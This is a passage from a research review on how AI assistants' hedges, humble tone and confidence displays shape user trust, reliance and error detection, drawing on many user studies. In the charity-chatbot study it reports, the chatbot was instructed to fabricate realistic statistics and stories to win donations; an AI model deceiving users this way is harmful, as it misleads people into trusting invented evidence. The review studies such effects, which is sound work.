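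These figures make the effect in the medical study look small, because people there still agreed with 73% of the answers that carried a first-person hedge, though some would have reached the same answer anyway. The medical answers also hedged only at the start. Several detailed, unhedged sentences with numbered sources followed "I'm not sure, but", and readers may have given those more weight than the hedge.

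Users may prefer an assistant that expresses moderate uncertainty, even if their reliance rises steadily with stated confidence. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players guess which words in a grid a one-word clue refers to, with help from a simulated language model. The model's advice expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, in phrases that ranged from "I'm sure that" to "It could be". Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and game performance, whether the advice was more accurate or less accurate.

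Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's confidence in a model's answers rose with the confidence of its wording, from low to medium to high (UC Irvine, 2025). The results are compatible because confidence that one answer is right is different from trust in the assistant that gave it. A player may believe each answer worded with "I'm sure that" and still come to prefer an assistant that leaves some room for her own ideas. This could also explain why players performed better with medium-confidence wording, if they followed very confident advice too readily and ignored very hesitant advice.

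Codenames suits a helper that expresses moderate doubt, because a clue can point to several words, so an honest helper is often unsure, and players can't look up the answer. In the medical study, hedges seem to have worked mainly by prompting people to look things up. With about 50 people at each level of wording, the Codenames study also doesn't establish where "medium" falls on a scale like Zhou and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues advise designers to put accuracy ahead of wording, especially for hard tasks.

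### Hedges beside sources

Search assistants usually cite sources, which can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens them. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested whether hedging gets people to open the source. Participants saw quiz answers with or without "I'm not sure", each with a source that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. They opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. In the medical study, hedges had not increased clicks on links, but participants could search the web instead. Sohn and colleagues did not allow outside searches, so the source was the only thing to check.

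This pilot study had six participants, so its finer results are fragile. Hedges reduced acceptance by 10 percentage points when the source was irrelevant and by 6.7 points when it matched. Sohn and colleagues take this as a sign that hedges mostly discourage reliance on badly supported answers. With 60 answers in each condition, the difference between those two drops is two answers.

The pilot suggests that a hedge can turn users away from a correct answer by sending them to a poor citation, a risk that larger studies could examine. After opening an irrelevant source, people accepted only 16% of the answers. Half of all the answers in the experiment were right, and the researchers had balanced right and wrong answers across the conditions. If about half of the answers people checked were also right, they rejected at least two-thirds of the right ones that came with an irrelevant source.

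## Humble or hesitant tone and how competent a system seems

A system can sound humble without ever opening an answer with "I'm not sure, but". It can keep its claims tentative, apologise or defer to the user throughout a conversation. "Humility" covers at least four kinds of wording, which may affect users differently:

| Kind of humility | Example |
|---|---|
| About a claim | "The canal probably opened in 1869." |
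| About oneself | "I may be wrong, because I often mix up dates." |
| Apology | "Sorry, I gave you the wrong date earlier." |
| Politeness | "I can see why you'd say 1859, but it was 1869." |

Humility about a claim or about oneself expresses uncertainty, but apologies and politeness do not always. A system may apologize for a mistake it has already corrected, and a polite answer can be completely certain, like the one in the table. Experiments on tone have often combined humility, apologies and politeness, so it is hard to say which of them changed people's opinions.

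### Eight personalities for a charity chatbot

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested how a chatbot's manner affects people's opinions of it and how much they give to charity. They prompted GPT-4o, an older model, to act as eight versions of Alex, a chatbot seeking donations for a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Rational versions argued from statistics and research, and emotional ones from personal stories. Authoritative versions made statements and said "we", while submissive ones were apologetic and hesitant, asked questions and said "I".

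The 360 participants lived in the EU or the UK and had given to charity before. Each chatted for three minutes with a randomly assigned version of the chatbot, said how much of an imaginary €10 they would donate, and then rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

| Change in manner | Competence | Trust | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational instead of emotional | +0.36 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
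| Pessimistic instead of optimistic | −0.37 | −0.22 | no clear effect |
| Submissive instead of authoritative | no clear effect | no clear effect | +0.21 |

These effects are small. The three aspects of manner together explain about 6% of the variation in competence ratings and less than 2% of the variation in trust. Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions.

The rational versions used many more numbers than the emotional ones, so they differed in content as well as wording. Some of those numbers may have been false, because the chatbot was instructed in all eight versions to fabricate realistic data and stories. People apparently gave it credit for statistics they couldn't check during the chat.

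Pessimism is also different from uncertainty. One pessimistic version was instructed to dwell on loss and death and to believe that donations wouldn't matter because it was too late. Participants judged competence partly by how well the chatbot performed "its role as a charity representative", and a chatbot that considers donations pointless performs that role badly. The drop of 0.37 points is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a chatbot expressed doubt about a fact.

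The submissive versions of the chatbot come closest to a humble tone. People rated them no less competent or trustworthy than the authoritative ones, and slightly more benevolent, although the difference in benevolence was only just significant at the 5% level. But many participants may not have noticed the submissive tone. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% identified whether it was authoritative or submissive. When it was both submissive and optimistic, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive.

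Genç and colleagues also analysed 800 sample replies. The submissive versions used "I" more often but did not differ significantly in their use of words that express certainty. The lack of an effect on perceived competence is therefore weak evidence that a humble tone is harmless.

### Hedged and confident explanations

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) changed tone more precisely, by swapping individual words. The 800 participants, all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each saw a picture and a short description of a social situation. They also saw an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with a step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or contained an invented detail.

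The researchers gave each explanation a hedged ("might", "possibly", "seems"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "obvious") tone. The hedges expressed humility about the claims and did not mention the system's own limits.

| | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error in the reasoning | 50.4% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
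| Trust in the system (1–7) | 2.56 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

Confident wording cut the odds that a participant would report an error by about two-fifths compared with neutral wording. Hedged and neutral wording differed by only 3.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence against confident wording than for hedging.

People reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none and in 39% to 69% of the faulty ones, depending on the fault. The average for faulty explanations is about 58%, which is higher than the figure for any tone in the table, so the table seems to include sound explanations as well. Some of the extra reports under hedged wording could therefore be false alarms. But tone mattered most when an explanation was missing a step, which was the hardest fault to spot, so it probably also affected how often people found real errors.

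Tone hardly changed average trust, even though trust depended heavily on whether people noticed an error. Participants who reported the error in a faulty explanation rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7. Those who missed it gave a rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. If noticing an error lowers trust by about 1.1 points, the difference between these two groups, then a fall of 6.5 percentage points in the share who notice would raise average trust by about 0.07 points, which would almost certainly be too small to detect with a trust questionnaire.

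### Tone and changes of belief

Tone changed people's beliefs in an experiment by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), reported in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Each of the 304 participants, all in the United States, judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions. They rated how much they believed or agreed with each statement on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI answer, and then rated the statement again.

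Low-confidence answers mixed humility about oneself (such as "I'm not sure") with humility about the claim (such as "It is not clear"). High-confidence answers used phrases such as "Undoubtedly", and medium-confidence answers used neither kind of phrase. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after low-confidence answers, 15.6 after medium-confidence answers and 13.2 after high-confidence answers. Wu and colleagues compared medium and high confidence with low confidence but not with each other, so it is less certain that medium confidence is the most persuasive.

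"Medium" here meant a plain answer with no hedge, unlike the medium-uncertainty advice that led to the most trust in the Codenames study by Xu and colleagues. The two results are therefore poor evidence that moderately hedged advice generally works best.

Participants also moved away from the AI's position more often after low-confidence answers (553 times) than after medium-confidence (429) or high-confidence ones (425), although each tone appeared equally often. Confusion doesn't explain the difference, because participants misread the AI's position about as often with low confidence (246 times) as with high confidence (248). Perhaps some participants took the AI's doubt as a reason to believe the opposite.

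For the factual claims, the AI's answer was always right, so moving away from it was always a mistake. The experiment could therefore show the harm a hesitant tone does when the AI is right, but not whether it protects people from wrong answers.

More detailed answers, with extra citations, facts and statistics, shifted beliefs by about 3.7 more points in the researchers' model. This fits the higher competence ratings for the rational versions of Alex, which also relied on statistics.

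Park and colleagues may have found no effect of tone on agreement because their experiment was less sensitive. The five-point difference between low and medium confidence on Wu and colleagues' 100-point slider equals about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Park and colleagues' average agreement ratings each have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. They also asked each person for only one judgement, after the AI's verdict, so they could not measure how far anyone's view had shifted. Their participants may also have held firmer views because they were judging right and wrong, and Wu and colleagues found that tone had the most effect on people whose initial beliefs were weak.

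### Why competence may matter more than warmth

A humble tone could make a system seem less competent but kinder, so its effect depends on how much each impression affects trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared competence and warmth in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed an older model, Gemini 2.0, to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each. In this part of their research, 58 people, mostly students, chatted with all nine combinations about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships.

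Raising a chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.60. A weaker change in warmth doesn't explain this difference, because people noticed both changes about equally. Their ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 2.97 points and of its warmth by 2.83. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human by 1.31 points, while competence made no clear difference to how human it seemed.

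However, instructing the system to show minimal competence may have made its answers worse as well as making it sound less able. The instructions also described confidence as part of competence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a confident tone from that of good answers. It shows that people trust a system much more when it seems capable, but not that confident wording alone would have the same effect.

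Trust rose by 1.97 points between minimal and medium competence but by only 0.34 between medium and maximal. If a humble tone makes an excellent assistant seem merely good, trust may fall only slightly. It could fall much more for an assistant that people already consider barely competent.

Genç and colleagues found that pessimistic wording lowered both perceived competence and trust, but rational wording raised competence without clearly raising trust. In Kadambi and colleagues' study, each additional point of perceived competence came with about 0.8 points more trust. At that rate, the 0.36-point rise in competence for the rational versions of Alex should have come with a rise of almost 0.3 points in trust. That is larger than the 0.22-point fall in trust that Genç and colleagues did detect.

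One possible reason is that people may find a chatbot competent when it cites statistics to win a donation, but not believe it because they suspect its motives. Users who ask a chatbot about biology have less reason for suspicion, so perceived competence may lead to trust more directly. This fits Mayer and colleagues' account, in which ability is not enough to earn trust if benevolence or integrity is in doubt.

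### Conversational style and false health advice

Conversational wording can make false advice more believable, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news article about an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received a false answer, written in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One answer said ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

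People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational style weakens people's assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. McVerry gives no figure for the size of the effect, so it is hard to compare with the effects of hedging.

The researchers also gave some participants a button to check whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of them used it, and trust fell only among those who did. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not lower trust. But people who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the button may not explain all of the fall in their trust.

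Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found that a chatbot's human-like style had no significant direct effect on trust in its competence or on trust based on its warmth. Their 1,256 participants asked a chatbot for investment advice. It used a friendly tone and small talk with some participants and a distant, analytical style with others. The researchers also varied its name and picture. The friendly style made the chatbot seem slightly more human, at 4.00 compared with 3.71 on a seven-point scale.

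Participants who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more, but the researchers did not randomly assign that impression, so people who already trust chatbots may also be more likely to see them as human. The conflict with the Penn State result may arise because small talk can seem unprofessional in a financial adviser. It may also arise because Liao and Sundar asked about credibility after a false answer, while Reani and colleagues asked about trust in an adviser.

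The Penn State result raises the possibility that humble wording could partly cancel the caution it is meant to encourage. A phrase like "I may be wrong, because I often mix up dates" admits doubt, but it also sounds like something a person might say in conversation, and that personal style may make false claims more believable. An experiment could test this by expressing the same doubt in friendly and impersonal wording.

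### Politeness, apology and intellectual humility

An answer can become more polite without changing its conclusion. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. All the replies said they were. A language model rewrote each reply to be more "receptive" without changing the verdict. This meant acknowledging the other person's view, stressing points of agreement, putting things positively and hedging.

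Two hundred people compared original replies with versions rewritten to be more receptive. They rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. For replies written by language models, the gain was only 0.13 points, perhaps because those replies were already polite. Participants also expected advice seekers to be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. These results favor polite disagreement, but participants rated quality rather than the competence of an AI system, and the rewrites combined politeness with hedges.

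Common tests of sycophancy may also penalize models for being polite. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to defer to a user's views instead of giving an independent judgement. When Isley and colleagues had human comments rewritten to be more receptive, the new versions scored as more sycophantic on these tests, even though 97.9% of them kept the original verdict.

The effect of apologising has been tested less directly. Alex's submissive versions apologised, but they also hesitated, asked questions and deferred to the user, so the effect of the apologies can't be isolated. They also apologised for bringing bad news or asking for help, rather than for their own mistakes. People might respond quite differently to "Sorry, I gave you the wrong date earlier", because it is evidence about the system's reliability.

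The first-person hedges that made people less willing to use Kim and colleagues' search assistant are a better test of humility about oneself. But intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own knowledge is limited, involves more than saying "I'm not sure". An intellectually humble assistant would explain what it doesn't know, change its answer when a user offers good evidence and keep it when the user merely insists. None of these experiments tested that combination. Park and colleagues suggest that explanations should show more humility, and say that their materials could be used to test whether this helps people find errors, but they did not run that experiment.

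## Hedging only where the model is likely to be wrong

Random hedges like those in Kim and colleagues' study would probably do more harm than good in an accurate assistant, so hedges must appear mainly on wrong answers to be useful. This requires the model to be less confident when it is wrong and to word its answers so that users can tell. Researchers have had more success with the wording than with getting the model's confidence to match its accuracy.

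### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell a model's confidence from its answers. In their first experiment, 122 of their 301 participants each saw 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with the default explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. They estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

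The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because a model writes its answer first and then writes an explanation that fits it. The explanation can therefore sound confident even if the answer was barely more probable than the alternatives.

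In a second experiment, with the other 179 participants, the researchers varied the confidence wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanations. People believed an answer more when it expressed more confidence and when its explanation was longer. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, in about nine words. The extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance. A long explanation may therefore undo some of the effect of a hedge at the start, as it may have done in Kim and colleagues' medical answers.

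### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then tested a simple rule for choosing the wording from the model's confidence $p$, with two cut-offs, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{“I am not sure”} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{“I am somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{“I am sure”} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

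With cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, an answer with a probability of 0.3 would begin with "I am not sure".

They tested this system by reanalysing the second experiment, in which wording was unrelated to model confidence, rather than by showing it to new participants. They kept only the judgements for which the wording happened to follow the rule. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy than with default explanations, and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was true for all three models, and the exact cut-offs made little difference.

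The simulation may understate the benefit, because the participants had seen many hedges that meant nothing and had no reason to rely on them. Someone who used a system that followed the rule for weeks could learn that its "I am not sure" was informative. They could also get used to the phrase and ignore it, which a simulation can't show.

However, better judgement did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and they were no more accurate when the wording followed the rule. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

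People can learn from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but not which answer is right. Suppose a model's answer to a question with four options has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average, so someone who knows nothing about the subject should still pick the model's answer. Doubting the answer helps only if the person has information the model lacks or can find it. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges made them more accurate.

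### Hedges from a perfect guide and from the model itself

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared hedging only when a model was wrong with hedging based on the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be wrong. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI system (GPT-4.1) which pieces to place. The system sees 24 easily confused pieces but not the pattern, and the person can't see which piece it picks. If the person asks for the pink piece and several are pink, the system may place the wrong one and report only that it has placed the pink piece.

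The 210 participants read these exchanges from the person's point of view. For each move, they said whether they would accept it, undo it, give a clearer instruction, or ask the system to explain. Only about 36% of the moves were right, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
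|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of right ones. It required no estimate of confidence, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. When an answer contains something users can check, specific detail may be an easier safeguard than a hedge.

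The perfect guide added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People who saw this guide accepted 34% of the hedged moves, while the group that saw only descriptions accepted 59% of the same moves. They also accepted slightly fewer of the right moves (74% compared with 79%), but that difference could be due to chance. They accepted fewer of the wrong moves that had no hedge (37% compared with 51%), so the hedges may have made them warier in general, as first-person hedges seemed to in Kim and colleagues' study. No developer could use this guide, however, because a system that knew which moves were wrong could correct them.

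For the realistic version, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well.

People accepted 49% of the correct moves that the model wrongly flagged, down from 87%. Their acceptance of the errors it flagged fell less, from 57% to 41%, perhaps because they already doubted many of them. They accepted slightly more of the errors it missed (62%, up from 56%), possibly because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

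These detailed figures are tentative. There were only 13 false alarms, and Poelitz and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance. The fall for caught errors could be due to chance, as could the overall difference between this group and the group that saw only descriptions. The clearest result is that people accepted right moves 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones with the perfect guide, but only 10 points more often with the model's own hedges. However, participants judged recordings rather than playing the game, so their choices had no consequences.

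When Poelitz and colleagues made instructions vaguer, the model made more errors and its stated probabilities spread out, as they should. When they instead added look-alike pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50% but the probabilities hardly spread at all. The highest probability often moved from the right piece to a look-alike and stayed almost as high. Hedging based on these probabilities will therefore catch confusion caused by a vague request much more often than confusion between similar things. A chatbot that mixes up two people with similar names could fail in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

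### What false alarms cost

Poelitz and colleagues also calculated what would happen if GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median. The models would hedge on 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but also on 41% to 48% of right ones. That might be tolerable in the puzzle, where errors are common, but it would be much worse for an assistant that is usually right.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges 60% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones. Suppose also that people reject a quarter of the hedged answers they would otherwise have accepted, which is close to the 25-point drop for the perfect guide's hedges.

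| | Wrong answers (20) | Right answers (180) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged by a perfect guide | 20 | 0 |
| Rejected as a result | 5 | 0 |
| Hedged by the model | 12 | 81 |
| Rejected as a result | 3 | about 20 |

The model's hedges prevent three mistakes and cause about 20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong answers that the model hedges, and $f$ the share of right answers that it hedges. If accepting a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as rejecting a right one, hedging does more good than harm when

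$$k\,e\,h>(1-e)\,f.$$

In the example, $k$ has to be more than 6.75. A wrong drug dose could easily do seven times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection, but a wrong trivia answer probably wouldn't. More accurate models need better-placed hedges. If only 2% of the assistant's answers were wrong and its hedges were no better placed, $k$ would have to be about 37.

The formula counts every false alarm as a lost answer. But people who check a hedged answer lose only the time spent checking, so false alarms do much less harm where checking is quick.

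### Why better targeting is hard

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models may never separate their right and wrong answers perfectly. They reviewed earlier research on factual questions and found AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, across models and ways of measuring confidence.

To show what such values mean, they simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUC of 0.71. Even with good calibration, cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers means discarding 52% of the right ones, which is 39 of the 75 the model would give to 100 questions. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of them. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUC is at least 0.95, which is higher than any value they found for questions of this kind.

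Yona and colleagues propose that the model hedge its doubtful answers instead of withholding them. They would reserve "hallucination", the usual term for a model's false statements, for errors it states confidently. Their goal is "faithful uncertainty", in which the wording of each answer reflects the model's own confidence in it. They compare this to a doctor, who earns patients' trust by distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, not by knowing everything.

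Hedging wastes fewer right answers than withholding them, but the puzzle experiment suggests that it still wastes some. A hedge can lower acceptance of a right answer from 87% to 49%, so many users will see the answer without benefiting from it. Faithful wording also can't help with errors that a model makes with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge will reduce them.

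Yona and colleagues' claim about the limits of discrimination (how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones) is a conjecture, and some of the evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4. Other researchers think models contain better information about what is true than current methods can extract. If so, AUC values could rise a good deal. Yona and colleagues doubt this holds for obscure facts, because methods that detect truth from a model's internal activity often fail on new kinds of questions.

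They also consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a model can hedge only the doubtful part of an answer, such as one date or one line of code. That would make hedging less tiresome, but the objection still has some merit, because Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use an assistant that hedged in the first person.

### How well models' words match their confidence

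A model can word its answers faithfully without being able to detect its errors, because its words only have to match its own confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised a way to measure this. They put the same question to the model 20 more times and took its confidence to be the share of new answers that did not contradict the first. They then compared this with how decisive the first answer sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an answer with a single claim,

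$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\lvert\text{decisiveness}-\text{confidence}\rvert.$$

Suppose a model answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and 12 of the 20 new answers agree while eight give other dates, so its confidence is 0.6. A flat "It was 1869" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6. If readers take "It was probably 1869" to mean a 65% chance, that wording has a faithfulness of 0.95. But if the model answers 1859 every time, a flat "It was 1859" has a faithfulness of 1, even though the date is wrong.

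The overall score gives equal weight to each level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. In 2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first Gemini models scored 0.52 to 0.57 without special instructions. The best score with instructions to hedge when uncertain was 0.70.

Later models have not done much better. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) used a refined version of the score on ten sets of questions. Even with prompts designed to make their wording more faithful, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. Because the scoring method changed, these results can't be compared exactly with those from 2024.

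Training can make a model's hedges match its uncertainty more closely. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to put a confidence number on each sentence. They rewarded numbers that matched the consistency of the model's repeated answers, and gave extra weight to good responses for which the model also predicted how well its numbers would match. Another model then turned the numbers into hedges. Scores for the match rose from 0.60 to 0.82 for Llama and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen, and neither model became less accurate. But after training they answered only 41% and 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most users would probably still be better off with Gemini, even though its wording reflects its uncertainty less faithfully.

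Telling a model to hedge when it is unsure has mixed results. When Tao and colleagues did this on a set of hard factual questions, the AUC of Claude Sonnet 4's wording rose from 0.62 to 0.82, while GPT-5's rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. In these figures, a refusal counts as zero confidence, so part of Claude's gain may have come from declining to answer. GPT-5 did much better with percentages (0.72), while Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were no better than chance (0.49). The best way to express uncertainty seems to depend on the model.

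Even unfaithful hedges could be useful if a model used them consistently. A regular user might learn, for example, that one chatbot's "perhaps" usually means it is 90% confident. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, the study calculated a model's average confidence in the sentences containing that hedge.

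Different hedges had similar averages. Within a set of questions, GPT-5's averages typically varied by about 16% of their mean, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 8%. The same hedge could also mean different things in different tasks. Estimates of GPT-5's confidence based on its hedges were off by an average of 11 percentage points for similar questions and 26 points for a different set.

Most of the models ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order from task to task. But for many of them, much of this consistency came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from which hedge it uses. This is a problem because people respond strongly to the choice of hedge, as Zhou and colleagues' trivia study showed.

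### Hedges in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include an expression of certainty or uncertainty in each answer to a multiple-choice question. When GPT-4o used strong wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. It was less accurate in Mandarin overall, which probably explains part of the difference, but it used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% of its English ones.

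In Japanese, most of GPT-4o's expressions (59%) were weak ones such as "I think", but these may not protect users from overreliance. Rathi and colleagues asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI system's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. Japanese speakers use weak expressions routinely, so people may take them as ordinary politeness rather than as a warning.

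Calibration also varies by language. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of openly available models in seven languages and found that confidence was better calibrated in English than in any other language except French, where the difference could be due to chance. Lower accuracy in the other languages did not fully explain the gap. Readers of different languages also interpret hedges differently, so a developer who sets cut-offs and phrases for English can't simply keep the cut-offs and translate the phrases. In Japanese, for example, a model may need a different cut-off for hedging, or a stronger phrase than the direct translation of "I am not sure."

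## Confidence labels and percentages shown to 5,151 chatbot users

Developers can also show confidence as a label or percentage beneath an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such displays on 5,151 US adults who used chatbots at least once a month. They also interviewed eight chatbot users and surveyed another 1,000. Four of the six researchers did this work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

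In the experiment, each participant studied a screenshot of one question and one answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one, which might advise watering the plant every day or starting on five times the usual dose. The researchers randomly assigned one of six displays:

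| Display | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Label under the answer | "High confidence" | "Low confidence" |
| Same words in a separate chat bubble | "High confidence" | "Low confidence" |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons | – | – |
| Source icons and a sentence in the answer | Experts agree | Few sources say the same, so double-check |

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

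### Trust before and after people knew the answer

People rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those shown with low confidence 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about the same difference, with right answers rated 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. On this scale, 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 "mostly accurate", so even the low-confidence answers were rated closer to "mostly accurate".

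The next table shows how much of the variation in trust each factor explained, after setting aside the effects of the others.

| | Before people knew | After people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of display | 0.3% | no clear effect |
| Topic | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.2% | 48.5% |

Trust was highest at first with plain labels and lowest with percentages, but no display differed clearly from showing no confidence information. This comparison is little help in judging whether the level of confidence matters, because it averages people who saw "85%" with people who saw "30%". Comparing high with low confidence is a better test, and that difference explained only 0.7% of the variation in accuracy ratings.

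*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that an AI system's certainty shifted people's confidence in their own decisions by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Relative to the length of the scale, that is close to the 0.15 points that Warren and colleagues found on a five-point scale. The effect seems much larger when expressed as the 12% of variation in confidence that the AI's certainty explained. That share is high because each participant saw advice with both high and low certainty, so differences between people did not add noise to the comparison.

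Correctness had a large effect on the second trust rating partly because participants knew almost nothing about the chatbot except whether its one answer was right. In ordinary use, people look at a confidence display before they know whether the answer is right, so the display could still be useful even though it had no effect after participants found out. Its small effect before they found out is more discouraging, although they had no decision to make and so had little reason to study the display.

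Users trusted the medical answers least. Warren and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics in how much high or low confidence changed accuracy ratings, although they suggest that confidence displays had weaker effects for medical answers.

### The case for cautious labels

Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when people learned that the answer was right and fell by an average of 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence displays and 0.41 after low-confidence ones.

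Warren and colleagues conclude that confidence displays should perhaps err on the side of caution. They argue that a confident error breaks an expectation the display created, and that people think following wrong advice is worse than ignoring right advice. The interviewees mostly agreed, finding low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. One said of high confidence in a wrong answer, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

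The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. The researchers compare the fall in trust after a confident wrong answer with the change after an unconfident right one. But trust falls after wrong answers and rises after right ones whatever the display, so most of that difference comes from correctness. It is fairer to compare high and low confidence in equally wrong answers. The effect of the display did depend on whether the answer was right, but that result was barely significant at the 5% level.

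People who saw high confidence may also have started with more trust. They had rated the answer 0.15 points more accurate, and their trust then fell by 0.15 points more. If they started with that much extra trust, they ended with the same trust as everyone else, which would mean the confident display gave the chatbot a small, temporary boost and did no lasting harm once people learned the answer.

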